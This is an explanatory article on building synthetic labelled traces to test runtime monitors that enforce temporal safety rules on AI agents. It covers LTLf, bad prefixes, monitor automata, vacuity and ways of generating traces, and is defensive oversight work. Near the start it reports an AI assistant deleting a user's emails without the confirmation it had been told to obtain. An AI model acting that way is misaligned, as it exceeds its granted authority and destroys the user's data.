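# Synthetic ground-truth traces for checking temporal safety specifications of agents

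## What are traces, temporal safety specifications and runtime monitors?

A temporal safety specification is a rule about the order in which an agent may act, for example that it deletes nothing before someone has approved the deletion. The agent can be a language model that calls software tools, a robot or a vehicle. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the agent's steps one at a time and reports whether the agent has kept the rule, has broken it, or could still do either. A trace is a sequence of the agent's actions. Rules and monitors can both contain mistakes, so testers check them with traces whose correct verdict they already know. A synthetic ground-truth trace is a trace of this kind that a program has generated.

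A case from February 2026 shows why order matters. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, had told OpenClaw, an AI assistant with access to Yue's email, to "confirm before acting". The assistant began deleting the inbox without confirming, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. The problem was that the assistant deleted emails before getting confirmation. A single deletion would hardly have looked odd on its own, since clearing inboxes is the first thing OpenClaw's website advertises.

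According to Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, whether a sequence of actions is harmful often depends on what happened earlier in it. A transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion can be dangerous because nobody approved it. Typical guardrails for tool-using agents inspect the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session, so developers have to write rules about history in custom code and rewrite it for each application. A temporal logic gives all such rules one notation with a fixed meaning.

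### From a log to a trace

A trace is a finite sequence of recorded steps, each an action of the agent or a state of its environment. Raw logs contain much more than a rule about order needs, such as arguments, returned text and the user's messages. The rule is therefore written in terms of atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent deletes a file". A labelling function decides which atomic propositions are true at each step of the log.

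In the running example, exactly one of three atomic propositions is true at each step: approve (a), delete (d) or other (o). A trace is then a string of these letters, and the rule is "no deletion before an approval".

One chain that Kekatos and colleagues replay consists of the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. With the three labels it becomes "o o a d", which satisfies the rule. The chain comes from a collection of attacks, so satisfying this rule does not prove that the deletion was harmless. The researchers' own labelling function drops the two read-only calls and keeps only the approval and the destructive action that follows it. The two versions are equivalent for this rule, because an o never changes the verdict. They would not be equivalent for a rule about what must happen in the very next step, because removing steps changes which step is next.

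In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give each agent action exactly one position in the trace. A tool's output goes into the record of the call that produced it and doesn't add a step. Their propositions are deterministic tests on these records, which check whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether the number of calls so far stays under a bound. For robots and vehicles, the labelling function usually has to read states instead of calls. In *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) use "labelling function" to mean a map from each state of a system to the set of propositions true in it.

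Labelling is easy to get wrong. Kekatos and colleagues detected approvals by keyword, and the keyword "ack" matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. A monitor given such labels can apply its rule correctly and still return the wrong verdict, so a correct verdict on a trace depends on the labelling as well as the formula.

### The language of the rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for programs that run forever. An agent's session ends, so the suitable variant is LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. Its standard reference, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013), sets out the syntax and explains what familiar formulas mean when a trace has a last step. Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and the temporal operators below. A formula is true or false at each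 step, and a trace satisfies it if it is true at the first step.

| Operator and example | True at a step when | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| next: X a | there is a following step, and a is true there | o a d | a o d |
| eventually: F a | a is true now or at some later step | o o a | o d o |
| always: G ¬d | d is false now and at every later step | o a o | o a d |
| until: (¬d) U a | a is true now or later, and d is false at every step before that | o a d | o o o |
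| weak until: (¬d) W a | the same as until, or else d is false to the end | o o o | o d a |

The other temporal operators except next abbreviate formulas that use until. The steps of a trace are numbered from 0 to n − 1. Then φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step k, with i ≤ k < n, and φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k. F ψ abbreviates true U ψ, G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

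The running rule, "no deletion before an approval", means different things with U and with W. Under (¬d) U a, an agent that reads a few files and stops has broken the rule, because no approval ever came. Hardly anyone who states the rule intends that. The right formula is (¬d) W a, which an agent also satisfies by never deleting anything. Satisfying a rule only because the situation it governs never arises is called vacuous satisfaction.

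Even with the right operator, the trace "a d d d" satisfies (¬d) W a, so one approval permits any number of deletions, of any file. LTLf has no variables that range over files, so a rule that ties each approval to a particular file needs either a separate pair of propositions for every file or a richer logic. Kekatos and colleagues use a first-order temporal logic, which can express "for every object".

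At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ, even one that is always true, because there is no next step. The weak next operator is always true there. Over infinite traces, G F a means that approvals recur forever. Over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, G F a and F G a both mean only that the last step is an approval. Conditional rules keep their usual meaning, so G(d → F a) still means "after every deletion, an approval comes sooner or later".

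### Safety properties and bad prefixes

The rule (¬d) W a forbids deletions before an approval, while G(d → F a) requires an approval after every deletion. After the trace "o d", the agent has permanently violated the first rule, but it hasn't violated the second, since someone may still approve the deletion later.

A bad prefix is the beginning of a trace after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this formally for infinite executions. If an execution σ violates a safety property P, then for some i, every execution that starts with the first i steps of σ also violates P. The "bad thing" that the property rules out can be anything that happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti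 and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for finite traces, with finite continuations in place of infinite ones.

For the running rule, the bad prefixes are the sequences in which a d comes before any a. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a bad prefix minimal if no shorter prefix of it is bad. Here the minimal ones are "d", "o d", "o o d" and so on. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a later approval cannot undo the violation. Of the 81 possible four-step traces, 40 violate the rule because a deletion comes before any approval, 40 have an approval before any deletion, and one, "o o o o", contains neither.

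Rules that something must eventually happen have no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every partial execution can still be extended to satisfy. F a is a liveness property because, however long the agent has gone without an approval, an approval may come at the next step. On finite traces, however, the session ends and F a is then either true or false, so De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not a fully appropriate term there.

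Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and one of their examples was until. In the running example, (¬d) U a is equivalent to (¬d) W a together with F a. The safety part, (¬d) W a, means that no deletion comes before the first approval, and the liveness part, F a, means that an approval eventually comes.

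A monitor that checks each proposed call before it runs can block the one that would complete a bad prefix. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the rule is a safety property and the environment has met the rule's assumptions, the complete trace violates the rule exactly when the online monitor would have raised a permanent violation at some step. This equivalence fails for a rule of the form G(trigger → F response), because the obligation can stay open until the session ends. The rule is then broken, although there was never a particular call to block.

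### Three verdicts and the monitor automaton

A monitor has to give a verdict on a trace that is still growing. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) proposes three verdicts, which also apply directly to finite traces. The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule holds however the trace continues, including if it stops here. It is "violated" if the rule fails however the trace continues. Otherwise it is "undecided".

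A monitor automaton computes these verdicts. It is a finite-state machine built from the formula, it moves from state to state as it reads the labels, and its current state determines the verdict. For (¬d) W a three states are enough:

| State | Verdict | On o, go to | On a, go to | On d, go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | undecided | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| q1 | satisfied | q1 | q1 | q1 |
| q2 | violated | q2 | q2 | q2 |

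On "o a d o", the automaton starts in q0, and the first o leaves it there with the verdict undecided. The approval then takes it to q1, and the verdict becomes "satisfied". The deletion and the final o don't change this. On "o d a o", the first o also leaves the automaton in q0, but the deletion then takes it to q2. The verdict is "violated" from the second step on, and the approval in the third step comes too late to change it. The two traces contain the same four actions, so a monitor that only checked whether both an approval and a deletion had occurred would give them the same verdict.

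Two verdicts are not enough. If the monitor reports "satisfied" after the first o, an operator cannot distinguish this moment, when the next call may break the rule, from the moment after an approval, when nothing can. Reporting "violated" would be worse, because it would raise a false alarm at the start of nearly every run. Bauer and colleagues make the same case with a rule of almost the same shape, ¬spawn U init, which says that a C++ program must not start any thread before it has finished initialising. Their monitor for it also has three states, and it raises an alarm only if a thread starts too early.

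Their example uses U where the running rule uses W, but the monitors look alike. Both formulas are undecided until a deletion or an approval occurs, and they differ only if the session ends before then. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) capture this difference in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* by using four verdicts, an established refinement that splits "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". After "o o", the formula (¬d) W a is currently satisfied because it would be true if the trace stopped there, though a continuation could still make it false. At the same point, (¬d) U a is currently violated. Xiao and colleagues also use these four verdicts, and let the current verdict become final when the session ends. A tester who labels "o o" must therefore say whether the label applies to a finished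 run or to the beginning of a longer one.

We can build a monitor that gives these four verdicts from an automaton. A standard construction turns any LTLf formula into a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces satisfying it. The verdict for each state depends on which states are reachable from it. An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if only accepting states are reachable from it, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A rejecting state means "permanently violated" if only rejecting states are reachable from it, and "currently violated" otherwise. In the automaton for (¬d) W a, q0 and q1 accept and q2 rejects. State q2 is reachable from q0 but not from q1, so q0 means "currently satisfied" and q1 means "permanently satisfied", as in the table. No accepting state is reachable from q2, so it means "permanently violated".

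### How large the automaton can get, and how to avoid building it

This three-symbol rule needs only three states, but in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Bansal and colleagues note that the growth comes in two stages. A nondeterministic automaton for the formula, one that may have several possible moves on the same label, can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making it deterministic requires tracking which set of states it might be in, and the number of such sets is exponential in the number of states. Kupferman and Vardi proved a matching lower bound, so no construction can avoid this growth in general.

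Monitors for typical rules are far smaller than that. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a well-known collection of specification patterns gathered from practice, and almost all of them had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. *DeepDFA*, a 2026 paper on temporal logic in neural networks, describes the automaton as "often quite small in practice". Long conjunctions can produce huge automata, but someone with forty rules can build forty small automata instead, and Xiao and colleagues use one checker per rule. However, separate monitors can miss that the rules can no longer all be satisfied together. If one rule is F d and another is G ¬d, no continuation can satisfy both, but each monitor still reports "undecided" after an o. Xiao and colleagues analyse their rule library for conflicts separately.

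Formula progression avoids the automaton altogether. After each step the monitor rewrites the formula into what remains to be satisfied by the rest of the trace. For weak until, as long as more steps follow, the rewriting rule is this: φ W ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ (φ W ψ)), and an atomic proposition becomes "true" or "false" according to the label of the current step. Applied to (¬d) W a, it gives:

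- on o: false ∨ (true ∧ ((¬d) W a)), which simplifies to (¬d) W a, the formula unchanged;
- on a: true ∨ (true ∧ ((¬d) W a)), which simplifies to true;
- on d: false ∨ (false ∧ ((¬d) W a)), which simplifies to false.

So the trace "o a d o" leaves the remainders (¬d) W a, true, true, true, and "o d a o" leaves (¬d) W a, false, false, false. The three possible remainders correspond to the three states of the automaton. Progression in effect computes the automaton one state at a time, and only along the path a given trace takes.

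The verdict is easy to read off the remainder in this example, but it can be harder in others. For instance, nothing can satisfy the remainder F d ∧ G ¬d, even though it is not literally "false", and a monitor must detect this to report violations as early as possible. Winkler and colleagues therefore run a satisfiability check after each rewriting. They also rewrite the formula twice at each step, once assuming the trace ends there and once assuming it continues, which yields the four verdicts. Satisfiability for LTLf is PSPACE-complete, so the hard computation happens at the individual steps instead of in a single construction beforehand.

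Whether progression or the automaton method is better depends on the formula. In experiments by Winkler and colleagues, progression handled 18% more benchmarks than the automaton method, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton method alone. For rules with arithmetic, such as a limit on how much a value may change between steps, progression was faster and succeeded more often. No method can handle every rule of this kind, because monitoring them is undecidable.

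Some safety rules need neither technique. The running rule, for example, is equivalent to G(d → O a), where O means "now or at some earlier step". Brunello and colleagues show that for formulas of this form, "always" followed by a condition on the past alone, a finite trace is a bad prefix exactly when it violates the formula. A program can therefore evaluate the formula directly on the log, in time proportional to the trace length times the formula length. This check only detects violations. Both "o" and "o a" pass it, even though the rule can still be violated after "o" but not after "o a".

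## What makes a synthetic trace a reliable reference?

A tester compares a monitor's verdict with the label on a trace. If the label is wrong, a sound monitor looks faulty or a faulty one passes. For a temporal rule, the correct label follows mathematically from the formula, the semantics, and the truth value of every proposition at every step. Changing any of these can change the correct label for the same run.

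### Three conditions for a correct label

The formula matters because a label only records whether the trace satisfies the rule as written. If a tester writes the running rule with U instead of W, the correct label for "o o o" is "violated", even if the tester meant W. Checking whether a formula expresses what its author meant requires other tests.

The verdict on a trace can depend on the semantics. Suppose a research assistant must meet the rule "every search is eventually followed by a citation", or G(s → F c). It searches, cites, searches again and stops, which gives the trace "s c s". Under LTLf, this trace violates the rule because no citation follows the last search. Under the three-valued semantics, the verdict is "undecided" because a citation may still come.

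The three-valued verdict on this rule is "undecided" for every finite trace, even for "s c", which satisfies the formula under LTLf. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, prove this for a rule of the same form about requests and acknowledgements. After any finite trace, an endless series of searches would break the rule and an endless series of citations would keep it. They conclude that no runtime monitor can be useful for such a rule. They also advise against LTLf for monitoring, because a log is only the observed beginning of a continuing behaviour.

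*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses LTLf because it starts from business processes, which are expected to end. Most agent sessions also end, so the LTLf label seems right for a finished session and "undecided" for a log that breaks off. The four-verdict scheme covers both cases. Under it, "s c s" is currently violated while the session runs and permanently violated once it is over. The empty trace also needs a convention, since an agent that refuses a task at once may leave no steps. De Giacomo and Vardi's original definition excludes empty traces, but De Giacomo and colleagues admit them, and on an empty trace G ¬d is true and F a is false.

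The truth values of the propositions are the hardest of the three to get right. As Bacchiani (2026) points out in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a formula can refer to events in the environment only through these values. If a program generates a trace directly as letters, the truth values are correct by stipulation and the label can be exact. Such a trace tests the monitor automaton but not the labelling function, which never runs. To test both, the program has to produce a raw log, and the tester has to know independently what each logged action did.

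Button names don't supply that knowledge. In a Dropbox example from *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), tapping "Delete link" only opens a confirmation dialog, while tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. A labelling function based on button names would mark "the agent deletes a link" as true one step too early, or as true in a run where the agent then cancels. A verdict can also come a step late, if the monitor reads the label of the state before an action. Bacchiani notes that it has to read the label of the state the action leads to.

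### Labels for traces, rules and steps

A label can apply to the whole trace, to each rule, to each step, or to the first step at which a rule is broken. For example, the trace "o d a o", where "d" is a deletion and "a" is an approval, breaks the rule "no deletion before an approval" at its second step but satisfies the rule "after every deletion, an approval".

| Label | Value on "o d a o" | A monitor fault it can expose |
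|---|---|---|
| whole trace | violated | The monitor misses the violation altogether. |
| each rule | "no deletion before an approval": violated; "after every deletion, an approval": satisfied | The monitor raises the alarm for the wrong rule. |
| first violating step | step 2 | The monitor raises the alarm only when the session ends. |
| each step, for "no deletion before an approval" | undecided, violated, violated, violated | The monitor reports "satisfied" at step 1 and "violated" from step 2 on. |

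A tester who has only the whole-trace label can't detect the last three faults, because the monitor's final answer is right in each case. These faults still matter in practice, since an alarm at the end of the session comes too late to prevent the deletion. After a premature "satisfied", the operator may stop monitoring because that verdict is supposed to be final.

Labels for single events are useful when one rule creates several obligations. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) describes such labels for DECLARE, a language for rules about business processes. An event that triggers an obligation is called an activation, and each activation is either a fulfilment or a violation. In "s c s", the first search is a fulfilment and the second is a violation. These labels let a tester catch a monitor that gives the right verdict but points the user to the wrong search.

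A trace with a label for each rule also needs a label for all the rules together. The rules F d and G ¬d cannot both be satisfied, so a monitor for the whole set should report a violation after the first o. If it did not, the separate labels would not expose the error, because both are "undecided" at that point.

### Vacuous satisfaction

The traces "o o o" and "o a o" satisfy "no deletion before an approval" only vacuously, because the agent deleted nothing. The label "satisfied" is still correct, but vacuous satisfaction limits what these traces can test.

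The concept of vacuity comes from model checking, where a program checks a formula against a description of a whole system. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. Their definition covered rules of the form "always, if p then q" in systems where p can never occur, and later work extended it to other formulas. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity, but the hand-written checks that developers put around software agents have no equivalent.

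*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a simple test for a single trace, using a logic with time bounds. The tester replaces one occurrence of a proposition, or of a negated proposition, with "false". If the trace still satisfies the formula, that occurrence made no difference. For example, replacing a in (¬d) W a gives (¬d) W false, which is equivalent to G ¬d, "never delete". The trace "o a o" satisfies G ¬d, so the approval made no difference. The trace "o a d" violates G ¬d, so the approval was needed to satisfy the original formula.

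The replacement, G ¬d, is the rule a monitor would enforce if its labelling function missed every approval. A tester would notice this fault on "o a d", where the monitor raises a false alarm, but not on "o a o" or "o o o", where it raises no alarm. Bacchiani draws a similar comparison with mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them.

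Bacchiani uses the replacement to examine what software agents have learned. In one grid world, the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset square at some point after any visit to an activation square. Two eight-move routes satisfy the formula and earn the same reward. The first passes through the activation square and then the reset square. The second avoids the activation square, so the reset clause never applies. If "reset" is replaced with "false", only the second route still satisfies the formula.

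The same paper defines a vacuity score, the share of satisfying runs in which a given part of the formula made no difference. A tester can also apply it to a test set. Of the 81 four-step traces in the running example, 41 satisfy the rule, and 16 of those contain no deletion. If a tester drew evenly from the 41, 39% of the traces drawn could not reveal a monitor that misses approvals. With ten steps the share falls to about 3%, but only if all three letters are equally likely. If deletions are rare, as in most office work, nearly all satisfying traces can be vacuous. Robots can also satisfy safety rules vacuously, for instance by never moving.

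The vacuity test has to target the right part of the formula. In "a d", the agent deletes something, but the approval at the first step already satisfies the rule, so the trace would still satisfy the formula if ¬d were replaced with "false". A definition that calls a trace vacuous whenever any part of the formula has no effect on the result would therefore include "a d", even though this trace is a good test of whether the monitor registers approvals. Vacuous traces are useful too. For example, "o o o" exposes a monitor that raises an alarm just because no approval has come yet.

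### What labels rest on in practice

When a label comes from a formula, a program computes it exactly, so errors can come only from a bug in the program or from wrong truth values. Many collections of agent traces do not use a formula. They label traces "safe" or "unsafe" in a broader sense, based on the generator's plan, the judgement of models or people, or records of what happened.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of models that judge whether an agent's run was safe. To train them, the researchers synthesised more than 100,000 multi-turn trajectories with a library of about 10,000 tools. For each trajectory, the pipeline first picks a source of risk, a way of failing and a resulting harm, and sets whether the agent will handle the risk or succumb to it, so the intended label is known before the trajectory is generated. A planner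 then writes a step-by-step plan, and other components simulate the user's request, the tool outputs and the agent's responses.

The label may be wrong because the simulated agent may not follow the plan. Fixed rules therefore check each trajectory's format, and rules and a language model together check whether its content matches its labels. About 52% of the trajectories pass. Some are rejected for unreadable tool calls or incomplete conversations rather than mismatched labels, so the 48% rejection rate is not a label error rate.

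The researchers took more care with a separate test set of 500 trajectories, half of them safe. Four models from different families voted on each trajectory and agreed unanimously on 273. Two experts independently reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled disagreements. People also checked a 20% sample of the unanimous cases and found no errors. This is reassuring, but the sample contained only about 55 trajectories. If 2% of the unanimous labels were wrong, such a sample would contain no errors about three times in ten.

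This test set was an early release of a benchmark that has since grown to 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the larger version in *ATBench*. They also start from a plan and build safe and unsafe variants of the same scenario. The agent fails in the unsafe variant, while in the safe one the risk is absent, or the agent resists it or handles it correctly. After automatic filtering, five reviewers from the author team audited the whole benchmark, with two assigned to each trajectory and a third for disagreements.

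The audit changed the safe/unsafe label of only five trajectories, or 0.5%. That figure may be too low, since the reviewers were checking existing labels instead of judging each trajectory from scratch. They corrected the more detailed labels much more often, making 165 corrections in about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories (129). When three other annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, they matched the audited label for the source of risk in 84.7% of cases, but the label for how the agent failed in only 67.3%.

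Li and colleagues do not label individual steps, so a judge can get credit for answering "unsafe" while misunderstanding what went wrong. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score on the safe/unsafe task, recognised 87% of the unsafe trajectories but named the correct failure mode in only 13.5%. Part of that gap reflects unclear categories, since people often disagreed about them, but people still did far better than the model.

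Zhang and colleagues label trajectories by the recorded effects of each action. They built an environment of 32 phone applications, 22 of them imitations and 10 real ones with added instrumentation. After every action, the application's backend, which stores its data, records what changed. A trajectory counts as unsafe only if an action had an effect that violated the user's authorisation or the safety policy, and the record shows which step caused the violation. Their benchmark has 210 unsafe trajectories, each with a harmless counterpart, and their training set has 2,239 trajectories.

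They also separate the violation from the point at which stopping the agent becomes justified. In their example, the user asks for a transfer to a particular person. The agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6, taps "Send" at step 8, which only opens a confirmation dialog, and taps "Confirm" at step 9, which sends the money. Only step 9 is labelled "unsafe", but a guard may block the agent at any step from 6 to 9. Some older labels instead mark the step where a risk first appears. Zhang and colleagues discuss one such case, a storage cleanup labelled at step 7, where the agent only displays a list of items. The confirmation to remove them comes at step 28. A tester who took step 7 for the first violating step would count a monitor that stopped the agent at step 28 as 21 steps late, although it prevented the deletion.

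Backend records are the strongest basis of the three for labelling what an action did. They don't show whether the user had permitted the action, which a verifier judges from the request and the scenario. Human annotators also checked the benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues report no label error rate. The method also requires backend access, which commercial applications don't normally give.

### Judgements that a temporal formula cannot express

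In many pairs of a violation and its harmless counterpart, the agent performs the same operation in both trajectories, and only the user's request differs. A formula whose propositions describe only the agent's actions must give both the same label. Zhang and colleagues tested their guard model on 35 such pairs. The model blocked the violation and allowed the permitted action in 22 pairs, but in only 7 when they removed its running record of what the user had authorised.

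A tester can add a proposition such as "the user authorised this transfer" and write the rule as G(transfer → authorised). The formula is then trivial, and all the difficulty lies in deciding when "authorised" is true. Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the instruction "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself permit a transfer to Ella's account. Their benchmark also contains pairs in which the agent sends the same person an abusive message in one case and a courteous message in the other. A temporal logic formula can distinguish the two cases only if the labelling function gives them different labels.

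Some judgements involve more than one trace. Li and colleagues' classification includes completing a task correctly but wastefully as a failure, and whether a run is wasteful depends on how else the agent could have done the task. An LTLf formula is true or false of a single trace, so it can limit the number of steps but cannot compare the run with a better one.

Checking the running rule requires both kinds of judgement. A formula can determine whether an approval came before the deletion, but someone has to decide whether "fine, tidy it up" counts as approval to delete these particular emails.

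## How are satisfying and violating traces generated from a formula?

To generate a trace, the tester starts with a formula and a desired verdict, then looks for a trace that produces that verdict. The simplest method is to generate random sequences of letters and use the formula's automaton to sort them into satisfying and violating traces. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), which presents a program that infers formulas from example traces, reports that this method can be extremely slow and that the examples are often so easy that a much shorter formula also separates the two groups.

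Random sampling is fast enough for the running rule, "no deletion before an approval", because about half of all traces satisfy it. It is much slower for the rule "never delete". With three equally likely letters, a random 20-step trace contains no deletion with probability (2/3)²⁰, so a tester would have to draw about 3,300 traces on average to get one that satisfies the rule. Even for the running rule, random sampling can produce examples that are too easy. Most violating traces start with a deletion, and a small sample may contain no other kind of violation. A monitor that checked only the first step would then classify every trace in the sample correctly.

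### Searching the automaton for a path

The letters along any path from the automaton's start state form a trace, which satisfies the formula if the path ends in an accepting state and violates it if the path ends in a rejecting state. A breadth-first search finds the shortest trace of each kind. It keeps a queue of the states it has reached, each with the trace that led there. It repeatedly takes the first state from the queue, follows the transition for each letter, and adds every state it hasn't reached before to the end.

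To find a violating trace for the running rule, the search starts in q0 ("undecided"). From there, o leads back to q0, a leads to q1 ("satisfied") and d leads to q2 ("violated"), so the search returns "d". Since q0 is accepting, a search for a satisfying trace returns the empty trace, or "o" if the tester requires at least one step. That trace satisfies the rule only vacuously, as the shortest satisfying traces often do, because an agent can comply with a prohibition by doing nothing.

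The tester can fix this by adding whatever the trace should contain to the formula. For example, to find a trace that satisfies both (¬d) W a and F d ("a deletion happens at some point"), the tester searches over pairs of states, one from each formula's automaton. The search now returns "a d".

The search can run on formulas instead of a finished automaton. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use breadth-first search to find traces on which two candidate formulas disagree. They search over pairs of formulas that progression rewrites step by step, and prove that the search returns a shortest such trace. The same search can generate labelled traces. If the second formula is "false", the two disagree on exactly the traces that satisfy the first, and if it is "true", they disagree on exactly the traces that violate it.

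In the worst case, the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the combined length of the formulas. Roy and Huang therefore try a pool of up to 5,000 short traces first. With three propositions that can be true in any combination, the pool covers every trace of up to four steps. The search over pairs begins only if none of these traces works, and it stops after 100,000 pairs. On their benchmarks, whose target formulas had at most seven operators and literals, these limits didn't change any final result.

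Path search produces short traces that a person can check quickly. But short traces make a limited test set, since a monitor that makes errors only after twenty steps will pass all of them.

### Asking a solver for a trace of fixed length

A satisfiability solver is a program that looks for truth values that make a propositional formula true. To use one, the tester fixes the length and gives each step its own variables, so that d₃ means "step 3 is a deletion". For four steps, the running rule becomes four conditions, in addition to the condition that exactly one letter is true at each step:

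- ¬d₁
- d₂ → a₁
- d₃ → (a₁ ∨ a₂)
- d₄ → (a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ a₃)

The solver might return a₁, o₂, d₃ and o₄, which is the trace "a o d o". To get a different trace, the tester adds a condition that excludes this one and runs the solver again. For a violating trace, the tester requires at least one of the four conditions to fail. The main advantage over path search is that the tester can easily require the trace to have 30 steps, to contain exactly one deletion, or to have that deletion at step 29.

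A model checker can also generate traces. It checks whether every run of a system satisfies a formula and outputs a counterexample if one doesn't. To get a satisfying trace, the tester gives it a system in which any letter can follow any other, and the claim that every run breaks the rule. A counterexample to that claim is a trace that satisfies the rule. Bounded model checking, a common version, looks for a counterexample of length 1, then length 2, and so on, with one solver call for each length.

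Solvers can also find a satisfying trace when the tester doesn't know how long it must be. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Rozier and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm in which a solver guides a path search and computes states only as the search needs them. One example is a formula with five obligations: a and b must each be true at some point and false at some point, and c must be true at some point. A trace can't end while both obligations about a are open, because a can't be both true and false at the last step. When the solver detects this conflict, the algorithm rules out as a last step every state that contains both obligations, not just the state it was examining. It finds a satisfying trace after computing 3 of the 32 possible states. On average, the algorithm was about four times as fast as the next best method tested.

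The solution a solver returns depends on its internal search order. Repeated calls may return many traces that differ only in a step or two. A tester who wants more variety has to add extra conditions or use one of the sampling methods below.

### Violating traces from the negated formula

Every method that produces satisfying traces also produces violating ones if the tester negates the formula first. With a deterministic automaton, the tester only has to swap the accepting and rejecting states. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms* generates its benchmark by translating each formula into an automaton, then drawing satisfying traces from the automaton and violating ones from its complement, so no trace has to be discarded for having the wrong label. It also adjusts the transition probabilities so that each draw gives a new trace. The benchmark contains 256 samples of 50 to 2,000 traces, and the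 traces are 8 to 15 steps long.

Negating the running rule gives (¬a) U d, "a deletion comes, and no approval comes before it", as long as no step is both an approval and a deletion. Negation needs more care when a formula contains "next". Suppose every deletion needs an approval in the next step, G(d → X a). The trace "o d" violates this rule because there is no next step. If a generator treats "not next a" as "next, not a", it will never produce this trace, so a tester won't learn how the monitor handles a session that stops right after a deletion. The correct negation of X a is "weak next, not a", which is true at the last step.

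Negating a combination of forty rules is rarely useful, because the negation is true as soon as any one rule fails, and a solver may produce traces that break the same easy rule every time. To test the alarm for one rule, the tester negates only that rule and keeps the other thirty-nine. This also gives the trace a correct label for every rule. Sometimes no such trace exists. For example, if "never delete" is among the other rules, no trace can violate the running rule alone.

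Each rule added to an automaton can multiply its number of states. D'Antoni, Kincaid and Wang (2016), in *A Symbolic Decision Procedure for Symbolic Alternating Finite Automata*, avoid this growth by using automata whose transitions can require several successor states to accept at once. Combining two of these automata with "and" or "or" takes linear time. Negation does too once each state's transitions are in a normal form, though producing that form can multiply the transitions. Searching for a trace that such an automaton accepts is still hard, because deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. They tested their procedure on more than 10,000 temporal formulas with finite-trace semantics, and it often beat existing tools.

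### Violating traces from a single edit

A tester can also create a violating trace by making one edit to a satisfying trace. Swapping the middle two steps of "o a d o" gives "o d a o", which violates the running rule. Other edits remove the approval ("o d o"), replace it ("o o d o") or insert an early deletion ("d o a d o").

An edited trace may still satisfy the rule. For example, swapping the first two steps of "o a d o" gives "a o d o" and swapping the last two gives "o a o d", neither of which violates it. The tester therefore has to run the automaton on every edited trace to determine its label. An edit can also produce a sequence that can't run in the environment, for instance because the file to be deleted doesn't exist yet.

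The type of edit limits which violating traces can be produced. Swapping neighbours breaks the running rule only if the first approval comes directly before a deletion, which is the case in 13 of the 41 satisfying four-step traces. Swapping can never produce "o o o d", because this trace contains no approval. Replacing a single letter can produce all 40 violating traces, because changing the first deletion in any of them to an approval gives a satisfying trace.

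Editing existing traces works well when the tester already has realistic ones, because everything around the edited step stays realistic. Negating the formula is better for finding violations that don't resemble any trace the tester has.

### Event logs from process rules

Researchers who study business processes have generated labelled traces for years because they need event logs to test their own checkers. Many of them write rules in DECLARE, which offers a fixed set of templates. The running rule is one of these templates, called Precedence.

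Chiariello, Maggi and Patrizi (2022), in *ASP-Based Declarative Process Mining (Extended Abstract)*, generate logs with answer set programming, in which a programmer writes choices and constraints and a solver finds combinations that satisfy them. Their program chooses exactly one activity for each position and then tests whether the automata of all the rules accept the resulting trace. It also chooses values for the data attached to each activity, so a rule can apply only to some values, such as numbers below 5. For an agent, such a number could be the amount of a transfer. The program was considerably faster than an earlier log generator that didn't use automata.

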